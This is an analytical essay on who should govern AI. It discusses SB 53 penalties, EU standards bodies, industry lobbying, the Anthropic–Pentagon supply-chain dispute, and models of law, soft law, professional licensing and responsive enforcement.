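Some changes to SB 53 are hard to explain as technical advice. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers withhold risk assessments of internally used models from the public. There may be security reasons for withholding them, and the state still receives summaries. But knowing how to test a model does not help anyone decide whether $1 million is a large enough fine. New York made the same cut to the first-offence penalty in its RAISE Act. Supporters could reply that a weaker law was better than another veto. Companies disagreed about SB 53, which Anthropic supported and technology industry groups opposed.

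### Who writes the standards

CEN-CENELEC's Joint Technical Committee 21 writes the EU's harmonised standards for AI. National standards bodies nominate most of its members and vote on the final texts. Participation takes years of meetings and technical drafting. Microsoft can pay an employee to do this, while a charity for disabled job applicants may not be able to spare anyone.

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against the power of corporate lobbies, identified 143 members of the committee. About 55% worked for companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Google, or for consultancies, and only 9% represented civil society. The group has a clear view of what the balance should be, and counting members does not show who persuaded whom. European consumer and trade union organisations can also take part but cannot vote.

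The imbalance matters because some questions before the committee look technical but involve values. Engineers from a software company may know best how to measure a hiring tool's error rate, but they have no special authority to decide how many errors an applicant should have to accept, and their employer benefits from a higher limit. A harmonised standard carries a presumption of conformity, so a weak one can undo part of what legislators decided. The Commission can refuse to give a standard this effect, which gives elected institutions some control, but delays in producing standards make them harder to refuse.

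### Lobbying and election money

In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the AI Act for two years. The Commission first said it would keep to the timetable, but in November it proposed delays, which became the 2026 amendment. Campaigners also lobbied, with 127 organisations signing a letter against the wider package of changes to digital law. The order of events suggests that business pressure helped bring about the delays, but the late standards gave the Commission a separate reason to propose them.

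The two sides had unequal resources. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2025 that digital companies and their associations were spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, about a third more than two years earlier. That total covers all digital policy, so only part of it concerned the AI Act.

American companies can also put money into elections. A political fund called Leading the Future began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund opposes what it regards as a patchwork of state AI laws. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Targeting him could discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February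 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Competition between companies makes it less likely that any one of them controls the rules. But people who lose a job or are refused a loan because of an AI system do not have a fund of that size, and their concerns may get less attention than the disagreement between developers. Engineers' views may also be lost, because a company's lobbyists speak for its management.

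### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Governments are also customers, and a large customer can demand that a company drop its ethical limits. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept contractual bans on using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts.

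Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on a court's account of what happened next. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk, and three days later an official ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

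The Pentagon argued that the law should limit military uses of AI and that suppliers should not add further limits. This has some democratic appeal, since voters did not choose Anthropic's managers, but the law may not have caught up with the technology. Legal experts told Fortune that American authorities can legally buy people's data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance. A contract that allows every lawful use would allow this practice.

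Anthropic went to court and won the first of two major rulings. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*) and found "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The decision left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that the problem was the government's wider campaign, which included ordering federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with it.

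A month later Anthropic lost in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The judges held, by two votes to one, that a 2018 law on procurement security allowed the department to exclude Claude from its supply chain, and that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

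Employees at competing companies had a smaller part in the dispute. OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, then signed its own contract with the Pentagon. Staff protested, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's later one, appeared to offer some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, although OpenAI had published only part of the text. Pressure from staff and customers may have improved the terms, but it did not stop the deal.

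The government's treatment of Anthropic also weakened protesters at other companies. Employees at Google were asking their managers to refuse terms that a competitor had just lost its military business for refusing, and Google could argue that doing the same would bring serious legal and commercial risks. The main risk of a military contract in 2018 had been losing engineers, but by 2026 executives also had to consider what the government might do if they turned one down.

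## Which level should lead?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about who should have the final say on how people use AI. Some scholars think the law should lead, some think companies should, and some favor a licensed profession of AI engineers. Others think none of these would address the main problem, which is who owns and directs the technology.

### The case for law

Paul Nemitz, an official at the European Commission, is one of the most forceful advocates for law. In *Constitutional democracy and technology in the age of artificial intelligence* (2018), he asks which of AI's problems society can safely leave to ethics and which need enforceable, democratically made rules. In *Democracy through law* (2021), he writes more bluntly that a society which leaves key decisions to corporations, self-regulation and ethics committees "is no longer a democracy".

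A company that sells a hiring tool has a financial reason to underestimate how unfair the tool is. Even a scrupulous company has no mandate from job applicants to decide how much unfairness they should accept. A legislature has a mandate from voters, and it can enforce its decision on companies that disagree.

The usual objection to government taking the lead is that technology moves faster than legislation, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the "pacing problem". In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Marchant adds that AI cuts across industries and agencies, and that some of its risks fall outside every existing regulator's authority. He predicted that no government would regulate AI comprehensively for some time unless there was a disaster. The EU proposed its AI Act two years later without a disaster, but many of the Act's duties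 still do not apply, so Marchant was largely right about the pace.

Floridi (2018), in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, has a good reply to the stronger claim that law can never keep up. He observes that people who say this often also warn that a bad law could destroy a whole industry. If law can do that much damage, it can also change an industry's direction. Officials' lack of technical knowledge remains a problem, however.

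Another problem with law is that governments buy AI, through departments such as the Pentagon, as well as regulate it. If nobody should judge a system they benefit from, government departments shouldn't either, so the case for law depends on courts and legislators being independent of the departments that buy AI.

### The case for companies and soft law

In the talk *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, Leung (2019) argued that companies are better suited than governments to solve AI's collective action problems and have the right incentives to do so. Leung considers states ill-equipped to lead, although people usually expect them to because they have legitimate authority, can pass laws and exist partly to provide public goods. The argument is strongest on knowledge, since a developer's staff can study a model for months before any official knows it exists.

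Marchant makes a more modest case for soft law, one that does not rely on companies' good intentions. Soft law consists of expectations that governments do not directly enforce, such as professional guidelines, private standards, codes of conduct and certification programmes. The IEEE, for example, drew on more than 250 experts for a draft guide to over 120 legal, ethical and policy issues. Organisations can revise soft law quickly, try several versions at once and apply it across borders.

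Marchant admits that responsible companies tend to comply with soft law while irresponsible ones do not, that its wording is often vague, and that some companies use it to make a problem look solved. Thierer (2022) also calls soft law a "second-best option". Marchant proposes that other organisations enforce it. Insurers could refuse to cover companies without proper risk management, funders could attach conditions to grants, and business customers could insist on certification. Consumer protection agencies could also act against companies that deceive the public about their practices.

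Soft law can be a precursor to regulation, a complement to it or a substitute for it, according to *Soft law 2.0*, published on the OECD's AI policy site. Frontier safety frameworks were a precursor, because California later made them compulsory. Technical standards complement the EU AI Act. The White House commitments of 2023 substituted for a federal statute, but companies' public record of keeping them is patchy.

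Soft law is least convincing as a substitute for binding law. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* points out that companies that govern themselves are both the regulator and the regulated.

Some supporters of private governance therefore want outsiders to judge developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations, which compete to certify developers. Gillian Hadfield has developed this idea as "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball has proposed a version that Fathom took up. But a certifier that needs developers' business has a reason to be lenient. The article proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers risk their own money if they misjudge a company. This could work fairly well for hiring tools, because discrimination claims are common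 enough for insurers to estimate their cost. Insurers would find it much harder to price the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

### The case for a profession

Schneier (2024) notes in *Licensing AI Engineers* that the debate about licensing software engineers is decades old. Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, proposes that anyone who builds commercial AI products should need a licence and risk losing it for careless or unethical work. One of Sharma's examples is the rush to build AI for COVID-19. A review of 62 models for diagnosing the disease or predicting its course from chest images found none fit for clinical use, although hospitals were already using such tools.

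A licence could make an engineer's refusal to follow an instruction more effective. A hospital cannot make a doctor see twice as many patients if that would mean malpractice, and Sharma thinks engineers could use professional standards to refuse instructions in the same way. When Google's staff refused to work on Project Maven, the Pentagon found other contractors. If the licence were compulsory, replacement engineers would have to follow the same rules as those who refused.

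Civil engineering is a closer comparison for AI development than the more familiar one, medicine, which Mittelstadt has shown fits poorly. Civil engineers also work in large teams for paying clients, and their mistakes can kill strangers. In 1981 a walkway at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. An engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change, assuming that a colleague would catch any mistakes. The professional society's conduct committee decided that the engineer who seals the final design is responsible for all of it. Sharma suggests that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should likewise be responsible for everything from the data to the safety tests.

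This would make it harder for team members to leave a problem to someone else. Findlay and Seah (2020), in *An Ecosystem Approach to Ethical AI and Data Use*, prefer to share responsibility among everyone involved in a decision, from designers to clients. They quote a practitioner who said that on a contract for another company there was "little room for thinking about ethics", because meeting the terms mattered most. Shared responsibility suits the way teams work, but a product that no one person has to sign off could have the same problem as the walkway.

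Critics of licensing say that professions use it to keep out competitors without improving quality. Sharma acknowledges that American cosmetologists need, on average, ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Medical boards also often lack the staff and money to discipline bad doctors. In response, Sharma proposes a well-funded federal board with equal numbers of practising engineers and members from outside the profession, and perhaps a separate agency to enforce the standards.

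Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care when the field is so young and agrees on so few standards. Sharma replies that fields mature by professionalising. That is plausible for technical questions, such as how to test a model on new data, but less so for fairness, where engineers disagree partly because the public does.

Employment and geography make the task harder. In the United States, most engineers who work for manufacturers do not need a licence, so their teams have often escaped this kind of regulation. AI teams also span countries with different laws. A state could still require a locally licensed engineer to approve any product sold there, wherever the rest of the team worked. But the company would choose that engineer, and could replace one who refused too often. Sharma would also exempt academic research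 and open-source work, so a group could publish a dangerous model without a licensed engineer's approval.

Choung and colleagues mention a milder option, which is to certify developers trained to anticipate risks. Certification would be easier to introduce, but companies could still hire uncertified developers. It would give engineers the power to refuse only if the state made it compulsory, so a strong profession would depend on law from the start.

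### Who owns and directs AI

Green (2021) thinks debates about technology ethics often miss the main disagreement. Almost everyone favours being ethical, but people disagree about what "ethics" includes and who gets to define it. Companies have adopted ethics in ways that fit their commercial aims. They ask for better conduct from engineers who have little power, and leave their business models alone. The payday lender's engineer who saw no remedy short of closing the business had this problem. An audit law, a review board and a well-trained team could all have left the lender's business as it was.

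But changing who owns AI would not settle every ethical question. A city that built its own hiring tool would still have to decide how large a gap between men and women to accept, and could train the tool on biased decisions. Governments that own AI may also use it to watch their citizens. Green is also concerned about who takes part in defining ethics, so one response would be to give workers and applicants a say before anyone builds a tool, as German works councils do for employees' data.

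Law can also change who controls a company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in charge, although this did not give the public a vote. Green's argument is most useful for testing the other proposals by their real effects and by which decisions they leave to the same people.

### Ethics before and after the law

Floridi combines ethics with law by dividing ethics into two kinds. Hard ethics helps to make, change or challenge the law, and may require breaking it, as Rosa Parks did when she refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Soft ethics guides what people do beyond their legal duties but within the law. Floridi compares legislation to the rules of a game, which determine what moves are legal but not which of them are good.

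New York City's Local Law 144 would let an employer keep using a hiring tool that has a low impact ratio. An employer that stops anyway because of the ratio is practising soft ethics, while a campaigner who wants the city to ban such tools is practising hard ethics. Floridi (2018) argues in *Soft ethics* that going further than the law can create opportunities and manage risk, which gives employers practical reasons to do so.

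Soft ethics is suitable only where the law is already reasonably good. Floridi thinks relying on it is a mistake where governments disregard human rights, and gives China, North Korea and Russia as examples. Hard ethics can be necessary in democracies too. In 2018, after American regulators dropped the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally, Washington became the first state to restore it by law.

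The distinction is harder to apply when the law is unsettled. If the employer adjusts its tool to select more women, it may think it is going beyond its duties, but the US Justice Department's 2026 opinion suggests that the adjustment could be intentional discrimination. A company can also practise soft ethics in its products while lobbying against stricter rules. Floridi's theory helps identify when a company is using one kind of ethics to avoid the other, but it does not cover what to do about a company that ignores both.

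### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) start from the observation that companies have mixed motives. Braithwaite had studied nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies, and found that some managers made expensive improvements even when they knew nobody would prosecute them, while others exploited any leniency. A regulator that relies only on punishment will offend the first group and spend its budget in court, but persuasion alone will let the second group cheat.

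Ayres and Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and get tougher only if a company refuses to cooperate. They draw this as a pyramid because regulators should settle most cases at the bottom. The table applies their example to an invented vendor whose hiring tool disadvantages women.

| Step, from the bottom | What the regulator might do |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | Explain the problem and agree on a date for fixing it |
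| Warning letter | State the breach and what will happen if it continues |
| Civil penalty | Fine the vendor for missing the deadline |
| Criminal prosecution | Charge managers who falsified test results |
| Suspension | Stop sales until the vendor has fixed the tool |
| Loss of licence | Bar the vendor from selling such tools |

The strategy is a form of "tit for tat", which the political scientist John Scholz had applied to regulation. The regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it, and cooperates again once it complies. If the regulator never became tougher, a company could save money by delaying and negotiating. The severe penalties at the top give it a reason to settle early.

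However, a regulator also needs the middle steps to make its threat believable. A regulator whose only power is to take a television station off the air will hardly ever use it, because the public would not accept this for a minor offence, and the station knows that.

A study of 96 Australian agencies gives the theory some support. It found a group of regulators that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or keeping drugs off the market, but almost never used them. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved more than others. Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* cites later evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of corporate crime deterrence. Braithwaite does not treat punishment or persuasion as reliable alone. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes Braithwaite as saying that "sometimes punishment works and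 sometimes it backfires", and that the same is true of persuasion.

### Whether AI regulators can use it

A regulator can respond only to conduct it knows about. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, ask what theories like responsive regulation offer regulators that struggle to detect breaches. New York City, which relies on complaints, has this problem. The EU's register of high-risk systems should help EU authorities detect breaches.

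Insiders could help regulators too. Ayres and Braithwaite report that inspectors in American and Australian nursing homes rarely finished a visit without a tip from a member of staff, and that friendly inspectors learned more than stern ones. AI regulators that only read documents will miss conversations like these.

Tit for tat also requires repeated contact. An agency may never inspect most employers in its area more than once, but it could deal regularly with the smaller number of vendors that supply them. Repeated contact is easier still with frontier developers, since there are few of them and each releases new models often.

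Many AI regulators lack suitable penalties. New York City can fine employers, but Local Law 144 gives it few stronger penalties to use if fines fail. California's fines are small compared with a large developer's revenue. The EU can impose far larger fines and force products off the market, but it cannot revoke the licences of hiring-tool vendors because they do not need one.

California's law does resemble another of Ayres and Braithwaite's ideas, "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules and the state enforces them. But in their version the state approves the rules first, which California's law doesn't require.

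The US government showed in 2026 that it can use severe measures. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had found similar capabilities in it. Restricted tiers are a useful step between full release and a ban. But export controls exist to limit what foreigners can obtain, so they are a poor basis for a general AI safety system.

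Tit for tat has a more basic weakness when a single mistake could be disastrous. It lets a company cheat once before the regulator responds. An inspector can correct an unfair hiring tool before the next round of applications, but if a developer publishes the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, nobody can recall every copy.

### Two decisions compared

Which level should lead therefore depends on the decision. The table compares two decisions: whether an employer may use a hiring tool and whether a developer may release a model with dangerous capabilities.

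| | Using a hiring tool | Releasing a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The employer has the results and the vendor's engineers know the data; inspectors can check selection rates cheaply | The developer's staff know most; few officials could test the model themselves |
| Incentive | Employers want to fill jobs quickly but may fear lawsuits; vendors want sales | The developer gets the revenue while people everywhere share the risk; governments may want the model for themselves |
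| Authority | The state can ban the tool and the employer can drop it; engineers can only object | The developer's home government can block release and the developer can delay it; engineers can warn or resign |
| Speed | The employer can act in a day; a slower regulator can still protect later applicants | The developer can act in a day; a regulator that acts after release may be too late |
| Legitimacy | A legislature should decide how much inequality is acceptable, and the employer what the job requires | A public authority has the best claim, but no country represents everyone at risk |

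For the hiring tool, legislators should lead on the standard and the employer on the individual decision. A law can set the largest acceptable gap in selection rates between groups, or require employers to justify a larger one. It can also make them report their results. The employer knows which skills the job needs and can choose a tool within those limits. Inspectors can check afterwards and use the pyramid, because selection rates are easy to measure and most mistakes can be corrected, though not always for applicants already rejected. Licensed engineers could also help, since many companies build similar tools and could learn from the same cases.

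A developer should not have the final say on releasing a dangerous model, even though it knows the most about the model. The people who could die in an attack that uses the model did not choose that risk, and they get little of the profit. The state therefore has the best claim to lead, and it has to decide before the release, as drug regulators do. This gives the decision to the level with the least technical knowledge, but outside evaluators with the same access as employees could supply much of what officials lack, and engineers could warn officials about tests that the company had skipped or misreported.

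Giving a government this power carries serious risks. Officials could block a harmless model, approve a dangerous one that the military wants, or punish a developer for political reasons, as a federal judge found the Pentagon had done to Anthropic. An independent agency would reduce these risks if it had to publish its reasons and its decisions could be appealed in court. A company deciding alone can make the same mistakes, and outsiders have fewer ways to challenge it.

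National approval would still leave developers in other countries free to release similar models. Fortune also reports on a letter in which AI researchers say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Hiring rules depend much less on such an effort, because a city can protect applicants for local jobs whatever other countries do.
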